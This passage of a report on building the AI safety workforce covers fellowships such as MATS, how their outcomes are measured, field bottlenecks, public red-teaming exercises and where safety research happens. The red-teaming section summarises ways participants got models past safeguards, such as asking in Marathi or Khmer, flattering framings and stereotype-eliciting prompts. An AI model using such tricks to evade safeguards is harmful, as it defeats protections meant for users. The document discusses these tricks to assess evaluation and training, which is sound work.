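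The week on testing models is closest to an evaluator's job. Participants rated their own skill at 3.7 out of 10 before the course and 7.3 after it. They thought they could have learned the material alone in 1.3 weeks, less than for any other subject in the course. These figures are participants' own estimates, and some still wanted clearer guidance on what makes a test strong. But for people who can already program, basic evaluation may be the easiest part of safety work to learn without a mentor.

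People learn to do research in fellowships. MATS, the largest, lasted 12 weeks in summer 2026. Each fellow had a mentor from an organization such as Anthropic or the UK's AI Security Institute, a research manager, a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, and free housing and meals. About three-quarters of fellows stay on for another six to 12 months. According to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis of the program's admissions data, about 2,200 people applied. A language model screened and scored the applications, roughly 600 people went on to apply to particular mentors, and about 120 received offers.

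Ryan Kidd of MATS put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800 when raising money for 2026. The cost has probably risen since, because MATS now offers each fellow $5,000 a month as a stipend and $8,000 a month for computing, or $39,000 over three months before housing. If Canada's national course reached a million students on its $13 million budget, $40,800 would cover more than 3,000 of them.

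| Program | Length | Selectivity | Teaching | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | About 30 hours | 76% got offers (2022) | Set curriculum | £440 (2022) |
| ML4Good | About 9 days | About 1 in 7 | Intensive classes | About €1,500 |
| ARENA | 5 weeks, the first optional | About 1 in 20 | Teaching assistants, work in pairs | Not published |
| MATS | 12 weeks, often extended | About 1 in 18 | Research mentor and manager | $40,800 |

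Few people seem to take every step. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships. It found only seven direct moves between ARENA and MATS, although 218 of the profiles belonged to MATS fellows. People may leave shorter courses off their profiles, but many fellows probably come straight from a doctorate or a job.

The fellowship also helps fellows get hired. The employers MATS Research interviewed trusted a known colleague's recommendation more than credentials, interviews or even publications, and a mentor has three months to form an opinion of a fellow. The fellowship helps less with jobs building safety measures into AI companies' products. Companies mostly fill these with engineers they already employ, because the work requires years of experience with large software systems.

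### What happens to the fellows

According to MATS, about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, but Kidd explains that this figure covers only people who took part before 2025. It therefore can't be applied to all 446 fellows MATS had trained by early 2026 to calculate how many work in the field.

An earlier survey shows more clearly what such a percentage covers. In 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programs, and 78% of those who replied were working on alignment, including interns and the 29% doing independent research. Only 72 people replied, or 46% of the total, so the true share could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the others worked on alignment, to about 90%, if all of them did. It was probably a little below 78%, since people who have left a field have less reason to answer questions about it. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of a 2025 survey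 with 123 respondents, treats the answers as an upper limit for much the same reason.

Clay looked people up on LinkedIn instead of surveying them, and also found that about 80% worked in safety. This avoids the problem of people not replying, but it misses anyone who doesn't list their fellowship there and includes some people who were still in a program. Clay had no formal definition of safety work and judged each person quickly. The groups behind the two 80% figures also overlap, because a third of Clay's profiles belong to MATS fellows. Clay estimated that about 30 of the 647 people worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams, where they could be making AI more capable rather than safer.

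| Program | Reported outcome | How they measured it |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | 25% of graduates in "impactful roles" within six months | No published definition or method |
| ARENA, summer 2026 | 6 of 26 had a full-time safety job to go to | Survey on the last day |
| MATS, 2024 | 78% working on alignment | Survey, 46% response |
| MATS, 2026 | About 80% in AI safety or security | Recruitment post; alumni from before 2025 |
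| Nine fellowships | About 80% in AI safety | LinkedIn profiles, no formal definition |

ARENA's result shows how misleading a placement rate can be. All six people with jobs had accepted or received their offers before the course began, so none of those jobs can be credited to ARENA. The course may have helped two others, who were in hiring processes that started because they attended.

### How many would have got there anyway

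Even a perfect count of alumni wouldn't show how many safety researchers a fellowship had produced, because fellowships pick people who are already able and keen, and some of them would have entered the field anyway. Jamie Bernardi, who ran BlueDot's safety course, argued similarly in 2024 that students sign up because the subject already interests them, so the organizers can't know which of the students' later steps the course caused.

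The obvious way to deal with this is to compare participants with applicants who just missed out. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), an audit of 17 programs by an evaluation expert new to the field, found that none had published a comparison with these applicants or any other group. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results. ML4Good responded by publishing its own impact assessment, which included a response rate and a cost per outcome, and it plans to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

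MATS is more open than most of the 17 and doesn't claim to have solved the problem. MATS's *Impact Analyst* (2026), a job advertisement from September, describes the organization's view of its own impact as "still more qualitative than it should be". The person hired will have to work out what difference one more fellow or mentor makes.

Until then, the evidence comes from asking alumni. In the 2024 survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but "possibly" is a weak claim. Thirty percent said they would have come without any stipend. Thomas-Walters takes this as a sign that they would probably have entered the field anyway. That seems too strong, because someone willing to work unpaid for three months may still have no mentor.

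A study of near misses would be cheap, because the programs already have application scores and much of the rest is on LinkedIn, but it might not be very precise. MATS put about 63 people on its waiting list in summer 2026. Suppose researchers compared 60 of them with the 60 lowest-ranked fellows, and 80% of the fellows went on to work in safety. The study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the rate among the near misses was about 57% or lower. To have the same chance of detecting a gap of ten percentage points, it would need about 290 people in each group, so several programs would have to pool their data. Some near misses would also have joined other fellowships, so the study would compare MATS with the next best option rather than with no training.

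Kidd raises a different objection, that MATS mainly tries to get strong people into the field faster. A staff member at ML4Good similarly said that the three best participants in a camp may matter more than the other 12 combined, and that a study of borderline applicants would miss them. The experience of Marius Hobbhahn, a MATS alumnus, gives this some support. He says Apollo Research "almost certainly would not have happened" without the program, and Apollo had 19 full-time safety staff by September 2025. Thomas-Walters replies that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both could be right about different people. Hobbhahn's testimony is about as good as evidence on a single case gets, but we can't infer much from it about the other 445 fellows.

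The cost of producing a researcher depends heavily on how many fellows would have entered the field anyway. If 80% of fellows end up in the field, MATS spends about $51,000 on each one who does. If half of those would have done so without the program, each additional researcher costs $102,000, and if nine in ten would have, $510,000. Outside assessors of AI Safety Camp, a cheaper program, estimated that 5% to 10% of participants became researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at $12,000 to $30,000 each. They acknowledged that some of these people may not have needed the camp.

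### Could a mass course find new researchers?

The hope is that mass courses, with millions of learners, will reach some people who would make good safety researchers but have never considered it. For this to work, some learners must have the aptitude, the courses must reveal it, someone must refer those learners onward, and mentors and employers must have room for them.

Some learners almost certainly have the aptitude for safety research. The 2026 ARENA participants had backgrounds as varied as epidemiology and particle physics, and 40% of the MATS alumni who answered the 2024 survey had no degree above a bachelor's. Experts can also overlook talent at first. When a senior researcher looked back at first impressions of 60 junior safety researchers, the two who had done best had initially seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". A course for ten million people will include many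 with the ability, though most will first need to learn to program, or to program much better.

There is much less reason to think a literacy course would reveal who will do good research. MATS has far more information about its applicants than any national course collects, and it still can't predict this very well. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared the applications of fellows in three cohorts with the ratings their mentors later gave them. The applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in the three cohorts' ratings.

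A standard coding test was a particularly poor predictor of mentors' ratings. Over three cohorts, a randomly chosen successful applicant outscored a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 70% to 78% of the time, but among those who got in, the score had almost no relation to the mentor's rating. This suggests that once people can code well enough, a higher score is little help in predicting how good their research will be. It doesn't prove that coding ability is irrelevant, because applicants with low scores mostly didn't get in and so were never rated.

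Applications were more useful for ruling people out. Mentors almost never chose anyone who scored near the bottom of the 600 or so applicants who reached the last stage in 2026. A national course could similarly end with an optional programming exercise, so that learners could see whether a technical course was worth trying. They can't learn that from an easy quiz on prompts and privacy, like the American course's.

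Referral from mass courses to specialist programs is currently the weakest step in the route to safety research, and the easiest to fix. The specialist programs already refer people to one another. MATS suggests that applicants try ARENA or ML4Good first, and ML4Good asks for something like a BlueDot course. The American national course instead ends by sending learners to a summit with motivational speakers. Learners on a national course are also unlikely to hear of ARENA, because it advertises in what it calls "relatively narrow channels", such as a careers site and a mailing list popular with people already interested in AI safety.

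Personal contact seems to matter a lot. In 2023, a large funder asked 329 people who worked on AI and other catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. A quarter named a university group and a fifth named 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization. Government courses were not among the common answers, though the survey came before today's national training drives. The funder had an interest in the result because it paid for many of the groups people named, but respondents named their influences without prompting.

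A web link at the end of a course would be a much weaker nudge than a friend at a university group. Learners who followed it might also struggle to learn the rest on their own. *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* reports that participants in TARA, a part-time version of ARENA, put their chances of finishing the ARENA material alone at 42% on average. They had chosen and completed a demanding course, so the typical graduate of a national course would probably do worse.

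None of the published alumni reports mentions a fellow or safety employee who started in a national AI program. This is weak evidence that there are none, because Britain's program began only in June 2025, most of the alumni data covers people who trained before then, and hardly anyone would list a 20-minute course on LinkedIn. MATS could find out by asking about national programs on its application form, which already asks about courses in AI safety. With more than 2,000 applicants a round, it would soon know whether people from national courses were applying and whether they got in.

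### What the field is short of

Even a well-designed referral scheme would achieve little if nobody could take on the people it referred. People in the field disagree about whether the main shortage is of applicants, mentors, managers or jobs.

AI safety research doesn't seem to lack beginners. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that research fellowships will have 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice the number of people counted in the whole field in September 2025. Some people do more than one fellowship, so the number of individuals is smaller. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. About a quarter of the people who applied to MATS for summer 2026 had applied before, according to *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*.

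Many fellowships also leave places empty. Their organizers may be right that too few applicants are good enough. But applications predict performance poorly, so some rejected applicants would probably have done well, and a wider pool wouldn't help organizers recognize them.

Mentors are a more convincing bottleneck. MATS's mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and Kidd thinks strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows. Suppose a national course sent MATS 100 good applicants and five got in. If the number of mentors stayed the same, those five would take the places of five other people. The field would gain only the difference between the two groups, which might be small.

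The same goes for jobs. If a fellowship graduate takes a post that an equally good candidate would have filled, the field hasn't grown. Thomas-Walters points out that nobody has published a test of whether this is common. Researchers could check how long safety jobs stay vacant, how often employers readvertise them, and why searches fail. Some of the larger organizations MATS Research interviewed had senior staff with time to supervise newcomers but no permission to hire, so they were short of posts.

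Automation could make things harder for beginners. The employers in those interviews expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years. They found that senior engineers got more out of AI tools because they noticed badly designed code, which junior engineers often accepted.

People who can manage research, run organizations or handle money seem to be scarcer than junior researchers. Organizers of a new training program for such people say that a research vacancy attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts often attract hundreds of applicants, of whom only zero to five meet the basic requirements. The organizers have a program to promote, and the leader of one small research organization told interviewers that hiring operations staff was not among its main problems. But the field has about 20 research fellowships, compared with about seven for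 everyone else, which together train around 300 people a year.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they are about different jobs. Additional junior applicants would mostly add to the number already waiting for positions. An additional experienced research manager could let an organization take on several of those waiting. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that a good research manager needn't be a great researcher.

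### Changing careers at 40

National AI training programs for workers reach many experienced people, including managers, accountants and engineers, but it is unclear whether AI safety organizations would accept them.

People who have tried to move into AI safety have had discouraging experiences. In interviews published in 2026, 18 professionals with an average of about 15 years' experience described their attempts. Most had spent hundreds of hours on courses, applications and volunteering, and at least three had left secure, well-paid jobs. One applicant for a job managing a small team went through eight stages over eight months, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. Seven eventually could no longer justify the effort. Three had won a grant or a paid fellowship.

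These people don't represent everyone who tries, because most came forward after reading an article about hiring problems in the field, which is likely to attract people who have had them. Employers also have reasons to be cautious. One received 670 applications for a single post, and another found that candidates with impressive résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials.

Still, some obstacles have little to do with ability. Several employers judged whether a candidate shared their values partly by which events and programs the candidate had attended, and insiders are more likely to have attended them. Several people in the field told a public health specialist with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in government, that former government employees were too rigid for it. A national literacy course wouldn't remove these obstacles, because a foundation badge doesn't provide the contacts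 or familiar background these candidates lacked.

Engineers have had an easier time. ARENA's earlier cohorts leaned toward mid-career software engineers, although only four of the 26 participants in summer 2026 had more than a year's professional experience. Security may offer the best prospects. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an analysis which found that nearly half the jobs at AI companies on the 80,000 Hours board called for information security skills. Very few programs train people for that work. A security engineer who took a national AI course would already have most of the skills for such a job, and might only need to learn that it exists.

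## Public red-teaming exercises as training

Red teaming is the only kind of AI testing that organizers have opened to large numbers of untrained people. At the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023, more than 2,200 people tried to make leading language models misbehave, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*. Participants had 50 minutes each and sent an average of about 75 messages. If such events turned some participants into red-teamers, they would be a much cheaper route into the field than a fellowship.

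Three later exercises, all from the last months of 2024, give a better idea of whether they do. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes all three. It is the organizers' own account, since several of its authors work for Humane Intelligence, the nonprofit that ran the exercises with government partners.

### How an exercise runs

Organizers first decide whom to admit. The online pilot of ARIA, the AI assessment program of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was open to any US resident aged 18 or over. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) instead asked institutes in nine Asian countries to help find people who knew their own language and culture well.

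Participants then get a briefing. The one in Singapore lasted three and a half hours and covered red teaming, ways to write prompts, and how annotators would judge the results, according to the University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024), by two Japanese delegates. NIST's *ARIA Red Teamer Orientation*, a short set of slides, advises people to learn the application's rules, try unusual cases, build up over several messages, and write down the conditions under which it fails.

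They also need a list of what counts as a failure. ARIA used harmless stand-ins for serious risks. For example, red-teamers tried to get a television guide to reveal plot twists, because an application that fails to withhold spoilers may also fail to withhold private information. In Singapore, participants helped write the list. Each delegation collected examples of prejudice from its own country and voted on which kinds mattered most. The organizers settled on four shared categories (gender, region or nationality, race or religion, and wealth) and left a fifth open for biases particular to one country, such as caste bias in India.

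Participants type prompts into a website connected to a live system. In Singapore, code names hid which company's model was answering. When participants think the system has failed, they flag the response and explain why, and an annotator accepts or rejects it. Judging the flagged responses also takes many people. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) lists 45 red-teamers at the in-person event and 32 annotators, 23 from the agency and nine who came with the delegations. IMDA found annotation the hardest part of the project.

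### The three exercises

| Exercise | Participants | Systems tested | Accepted findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA pilot, online, September–October 2024 | 457 US residents enrolled | Three language models | No separate count for red-teaming |
| CAMLIS security conference, Virginia, October 2024 | The 30 top scorers from ARIA | Llama, Anote, Synthesia's avatar generator, a Robust Intelligence security product | 139 |
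| IMDA, in person, November 2024 | 45 red-teamers and 9 annotators from nine countries | SEA-LION, Claude 3.5, Aya, Llama 3.1 | 1,335 of 2,209 flagged |
| IMDA, online, December 2024 | 308 people from seven countries | The same four models | 1,887 of 3,104 flagged |

"Untrained" is a loose description of these participants. ARIA was open to anyone, but its organizers specifically invited AI researchers, security specialists, software engineers and lawyers, among others. Kennedy and colleagues don't give a breakdown of who took part. IMDA describes its in-person participants as mainly experts in language and culture rather than AI, but the Japanese delegation included people from Japan's AI Safety Institute and from a research center for language models.

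ARIA's results are hard to attribute to the public because NIST's full report (2025) combines the red-teamers' conversations with those of ordinary users and with automated tests, 508 in all. Annotators who had presumably first agreed on how to judge found a broken rule in 49 of 267 judgments, or 18%. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, count seven submitted applications, more than the three models Kennedy and colleagues mention, perhaps because several applications can share a model.

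NIST gives sample scores for three applications by type of test, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk. A travel planner scored 0.7 on NIST's prepared questions and 2.9 with the red-teamers, and a television guide scored 2.3 and 3.6. The red-teamers had found problems that the prepared questions missed. But a meal planner scored 6.3 on eight prepared questions and 3.4 with the red-teamers, so red-teaming doesn't always produce the higher risk score.

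At CAMLIS, the 30 top scorers worked in two teams. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which relies on *WIRED*'s reporting, states that they found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Llama, for instance, gave out information about joining terrorist groups when people asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. The teams also assessed whether NIST's official list of AI risks was useful for red teaming, and some of its categories turned out to be too vague to use.

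### What local knowledge added

The Singapore exercise has the best examples of failures that a technical expert from elsewhere would probably miss. One participant asked a model in English to write a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners, one convicted of gambling, one of drunkenness and one of drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drinker an Indian one and the drug user a Malay one. Someone who didn't know Singapore's ethnic stereotypes would see nothing wrong with the conversation. Thai participants gave a model a false, insulting meaning for an idiom about older women, and the model repeated it.

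Flattering questions worked too. Models that might refuse to name a country's poorest city would name its richest, which reveals much the same prejudice.

IMDA also reported that annotators accepted 67% of the responses flagged in Asian languages and 49% of those flagged in English, and took this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English. The comparison is less reliable than it looks because IMDA's staff judged the English responses, while each delegation's own annotator judged those in its language, in a contest with team prizes. More generous marking by the delegations' annotators could explain some of the gap. According to the University of Tokyo report, the delegates from Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore thought it was easier to get harmful answers in English, although IMDA found high success rates in their own languages. IMDA calls the results indicative and notes that the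 participants' fluency affected them.

The basic finding still seems right. In 2026, IMDA repeated the exercise with more than 80 people from 14 countries, this time to see whether applications would leak confidential data. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), an early summary of the results, reports that one participant needed over an hour and 58 techniques to succeed in English, while a single simple question in Khmer worked at once on the same application. A company that tested only in English would have thought the application fairly secure.

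### What participants learn

Organizers and supporters often claim that people learn from these events. After DEF CON 2023, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Red Teaming Large Language Models at DEF CON 31* described participants as leaving with a better understanding of how language models work. That is plausible, but the three exercises of 2024 provide little evidence either way. Kennedy and colleagues did not follow up with participants. NIST asked red-teamers in a questionnaire how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and whether they had changed strategy, but not what they had learned to do. IMDA analyzed the models' answers rather than the participants' progress.

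IMDA's figures allow a rough comparison. Annotators accepted 60% of what the in-person group flagged after a half day of training, and 61% of what the online group flagged, though most of that group presumably didn't have the training. So the training didn't obviously make people better at recognizing a failure. It may have made them faster, since in-person participants averaged about 30 accepted findings each in four hours, and online participants averaged about six each over 12 days. But the online participants came and went as they liked, and some may hardly have tried.

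The most detailed account of learning comes from one person, a humanities PhD who blogs on a Williams College site. In *Red Teaming 2*, the writer describes advancing from the online ARIA round to CAMLIS and gaining "a hugely unexpected amount of insight" into how hard it is to keep AI tools safe when ordinary language can defeat them. The writer also met people from NIST, the White House, Microsoft and Meta. Because safety employers rely so much on personal contacts, those conversations could help a newcomer more than the practice. But the writer was among the top 30 of several hundred participants, so this experience is weak evidence about the rest.

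Public red-teaming exercises may be better at finding skilled people than at training them. In a red-teaming contest with 217 active players, 98% of the active teams finished the first task and 34% finished the last, according to HackerOne's *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF*. ARIA used its scores to choose the CAMLIS team. But a high score doesn't show that the exercise taught the skill, since many of the best players may already have had it.

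There is better evidence that institutions come back. Seven of IMDA's nine partner institutes from 2024 took part again in 2026, including the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and Hanoi University of Science and Technology. IMDA also reported that IndiaAI, the mission behind India's free course, was considering a similar exercise in more Indian languages. If the same institutes keep recruiting and briefing people, they may end up with staff who can run a test without Singapore's help, which would be a more lasting gain than a single afternoon of red-teaming for 45 people.

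### The charge of performance

Critics have long suspected that red teaming is partly for show. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, asked in their subtitle whether it was a "silver bullet or security theater" and pointed out that the term had no settled meaning. Majumdar and colleagues judge red teaming by whether anyone tracks and fixes the problems it finds. They also object to treating it as a hunt for "gotcha" moments, because it began as a way of questioning whole plans, including whether to build a system at all.

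By that standard, CAMLIS did worst. Its organizers finished a report, but the government never published it. The Williams blogger, who helped write the report, confirms this in *unofficial publication* (2025). People familiar with the matter told *WIRED* that officials wanted to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment. Company representatives attended, so their companies may have fixed some of the 139 problems, but outsiders can't check, and other companies can't learn from the findings.

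The other two exercises produced more lasting material. NIST published its report on the pilot after a year, then a manual for planning similar evaluations in September 2026. IMDA published its instructions, scoring rules and many examples within three months, and planned to turn the data into a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions that developers can reuse.

For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 people and observed three public events. They concluded that the public gets to test only finished systems and has no say while companies are designing them, though they think the events help to educate people about living with AI. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite earlier research that argues, more harshly, that such consultation often extracts people's knowledge without giving them any power over the decisions.

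The organizers respond that company red teams have serious gaps of their own. Kennedy and colleagues argue that in-house teams are often too uniform, know too much about what they are testing, and rely on the developer's idea of harm. A public body can recruit from a whole country and set its own agenda. The Singapore exercise supports this fairly well, because the participants chose which biases to test. ARIA supports it less, since NIST wrote the scenarios in advance.

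The organizers have a weaker answer to the complaint that participants lack expertise. In Singapore, annotators rejected about two in five of the responses that participants flagged. IMDA also admits that some prompts forced the model to choose between two groups, and that the model may have picked whichever came first. Repeating those prompts with the order reversed would have shown whether it did. An evaluator would do that routinely, but a sociologist competing for a prize in a two-hour session probably wouldn't think of it. Pairing sociologists with evaluators would fix this and teach the sociologists something about evaluation.

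### Red-teamers or test data?

For the few hours an event lasts, participants do reasonably well on the five questions and can fairly be called red-teamers. They probe a system rather than check one answer, invent their own prompts, have access to it, mostly don't work for the developer, and leave a record that others can use. There are some doubts about independence, because the companies at CAMLIS had volunteered their products, and AI Singapore both developed one of the models and served as Singapore's partner institute.

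Participants keep little of this after the event. Their access ends, and most of the method stays with the organizers, who set the rules, wrote the marking guide and analyzed the results. Participants helped to define the harms only in Singapore. Even there, IMDA put benchmark data ahead of training when it set the scoring rules. It gave three points for a failure after one prompt and none for a failure that took four or more, because short exchanges are easier to turn into a benchmark. This made sense for the data, but it gave participants no reason to practice the longer attacks that a working red-teamer also needs.

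An organizer who only wants data can collect far more of it with a prize contest. In spring 2025, the company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute invited the public to attack 22 models. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successful attacks in 1.8 million attempts. The prizes totaled $171,800, or less than $3 per successful attack, excluding the cost of running the contest.

An event meant to train people would look more like DEF CON's 2024 exercise. According to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024), participants focused on reporting flaws in a single model, and all of them used Inspect, an open-source testing tool from the UK AI Safety Institute. They could keep using Inspect at home on any model they had access to.

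## Where AI safety researchers work

The organizations that hire AI safety researchers are mostly in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, with smaller groups in Washington, Oxford and a few other cities. People who learn to test AI elsewhere may therefore have to move to find paid work. Papers on AI safety come from many more places, so how concentrated the field looks depends on whether one counts papers, organizations or people.

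### Papers by country

The best international count is the Research Almanac from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory. In its count, about 21% of the English-language AI safety articles published from 2019 to 2024 had American authors, and 12% had Chinese authors. The Observatory has a comparable count for all AI research, so readers can see which countries do an unusual amount of safety work.

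| Country | AI safety articles | Share of all safety articles | Share of all AI articles | Safety articles per 100 AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 14% | 4.5 |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 25% | 1.5 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 4% | 3.9 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 4% | 3.2 |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 10% | 1.2 |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 2% | 3.4 |

Safety makes up about three times as large a share of AI research in the United States as in China. India publishes more AI research than any country except China and the United States, but very little of it is on safety. Its output of safety articles still grew by 1,481% over the period, which would mean about 65 articles in 2019 and 1,000 in 2024 if growth was steady.

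The articles in this count are spread across many organizations. Carnegie Mellon University has the most, with 646, or about 1% of the total, and the ten most productive organizations together account for at most 8%.

### Why America's share fell from 40% to 21%

Earlier releases of the Almanac gave the United States a much larger share. The Emerging Technology Observatory published the figures for 2017–2022 in *The state of global AI safety research* and those for 2018–2023 in *Still a drop in the bucket*. The latest total is calculated from the country shares.

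| Years covered | Articles | US share | Chinese share | US share of top-cited tenth | Chinese share of top-cited tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
| 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | About 56,000 | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

These figures don't show that American researchers lost half their share of the field in two years. Each release covers five of the same six years as the one before, so the shares shouldn't move this much. The first two releases imply about 12,000 and 13,500 American articles, so moving the window forward by a year added 15,000 articles but only 1,500 American ones. The latest American count is lower than both, although American output rose by 66% between 2019 and 2024.

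Corrections to the data probably explain much of the latest drop. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* reports that staff rebuilt the records of where authors work, which lowered some publication counts. They also removed one large commercial source, which reduced their publications by about 7%, but found that the loss was fairly even across regions. The latest figures build on the corrected records, according to the Observatory's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. None of these announcements mentions the American share of safety research. Faster growth in other countries must also account for some of the fall.

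The corrected 21% is still easy to misread because articles with no known country stay in the total, which lowers every country's share. If a quarter of the articles had no country, for example, America's share of the rest would be 28%. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, the count also goes by authors' employers rather than their nationality. A Chinese citizen at Stanford adds to the American total, and a joint paper from Stanford and Tsinghua University in Beijing counts once for each country.

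The count also includes a lot of work that safety organizations wouldn't consider their own. The Emerging Technology Observatory defines AI safety research as work on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions "with minimal adverse side effects". That covers bias, explainability and robustness to bad data as well as alignment, so a paper on helping a self-driving car see through fog could qualify. The German engineering company Bosch is among the ten companies with the most safety articles.

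Even people find such a broad definition difficult to apply. Two annotators who read the same 256 articles agreed on 75% of them, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the underlying database. The model that sorts the rest does about as well as one could expect. Roughly 27% of the articles it labels as safety research are about something else, and it misses about 20% of the actual safety research.

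### Who publishes at the main conferences

The project that used a language model to sort papers from three leading machine-learning conferences defined safety more narrowly, putting fairness and general reliability in separate categories. It found 2,328 safety papers among the 55,794 accepted since 2019. For the years up to 2024, it found 585, or about one for every 96 articles in the Almanac. Much of the difference arises because the Almanac also covers journals, preprints and other conferences.

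The project then looked for known safety organizations and funders behind each paper and picked the organization that had probably led the work. MATS came first with 48 papers, followed by Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, with 46, and Google DeepMind with 42. Together, these three led only about 6% of the safety papers.

AI companies look much more important if every co-author counts. Google DeepMind then has 107 papers, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51, because their staff often advise on or contribute to work that others lead. The lead counts for MATS and Mila are also a little generous, because the project credited a fellowship even when a paper mentioned it only in the acknowledgments, and was more lenient about giving the lead to Mila than to companies.

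Funding is more concentrated than authorship. Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers. The next most common philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in 10.

Only about 600 of the 2,328 papers had a confirmed link to any of these organizations or funders. The project estimates that it missed around 10% of the links to organizations, but adding those would still leave most papers without a link. Most people who write safety papers work elsewhere, probably at universities, and the project didn't record in which countries. A university group that publishes one safety paper a year probably can't offer a newcomer a job in the field.

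### The main cities

The AI safety field looks most geographically concentrated in its jobs. People in the field usually name San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington as the main centers, followed by Boston, New York, Toronto, Singapore and Cambridge in England.

The September 2025 headcount of safety organizations supports the first part of this list. Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, all in the Bay Area, had 96 technical FTEs between them. The UK's AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research, all headquartered in London, had 99. Together, these seven organizations employed about a third of the technical field, though some of their staff work in other offices. Organizations that mainly test AI had 100 FTEs, of which 69 were at London organizations and the other 31 at METR in Berkeley.

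Job advertisements are similarly lopsided. From March 2023 to March 2026, the 80,000 Hours job board listed 3,654 posts in AI safety and security. About 6% were at universities and 18% at six AI companies. Of the 386 posts at public institutions, 215 were at the AI Security Institute, and most of the others were in Britain or the United States. The board leaves out jobs that organizations fill privately, and its editors may be more likely to notice openings in London and California than in Seoul.

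There is little direct evidence on where safety researchers live or come from. A survey of alignment researchers asked about location, but its write-up barely uses the answers. The closest substitute is a 2024 survey of people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has supplied many of the field's researchers. About 34% of respondents lived in the United States, 13.5% in Britain and 32% elsewhere in Europe. Only about 20% lived in London, the Bay Area, Washington or New York. Most of these respondents don't work in AI safety, but if they are typical of people who might, interest in the field is spread across many more places than its jobs are.

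### What holds people there

Employers stay near one another because a researcher in London or the Bay Area can change jobs without moving house, and a new organization can hire people who already live nearby. Some organizations share buildings, such as Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London.

Mentors have a similar effect. MATS runs its fellowship in Berkeley and London, but its *Frequently Asked Questions* says fellows should expect to go to Berkeley unless they have a reason not to. Only a few MATS mentors were in Britain when that page was written. A fellow who spends three months in Berkeley will probably get their most useful job recommendations from people who work there.

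Access to models is probably the strongest reason some researchers stay where they are. Someone who wants to study a model before release or without its safeguards usually needs a job at the company or at one of the few evaluators it works with. Funding depends less on location. A grantmaker in San Francisco can pay a researcher in Nairobi, though it may find researchers easier to judge if its staff or other grantees have met them.

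Visa problems keep some people out of the Bay Area, but these people may go to London, the field's other main center, rather than stay in their home countries. MATS offered immigration support for its Berkeley office in autumn 2026, and it can place fellows in London if their American visas don't arrive in time.

### How general AI talent differs

Most of this clustering is common to AI work in general. Brookings found that more than 60% of American job advertisements for generative AI in the year to July 2023 were in ten metropolitan areas, and nearly a quarter were in the Bay Area. Safety researchers would probably gather around San Francisco even without a reason specific to safety, because so much other AI work is there.

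Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026) maps 1.6 million technical AI professionals, using public career profiles and similar sources. Bengaluru has more than 207,000 of them, over twice as many as any American city. San Francisco has 3.34 specialist AI researchers and engineers per 1,000 residents, Seattle 2.81 and Amsterdam 2.46. Germany has more than 17,000 of these specialists in total. Of these places, only San Francisco is usually listed as a safety center. Oxford and Berkeley are listed mainly because the field developed around their universities, and Washington because of the government.

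Safety jobs seem to be concentrated where a few companies, governments and universities are, rather than wherever there are many AI workers. India is the clearest example. Interface estimates that people with first degrees from India make up over 16% of the world's AI workforce, four times India's share of safety articles. A graduate of India's national course who later learned to test AI would have many technology companies nearby but few of the safety organizations that are usually counted.

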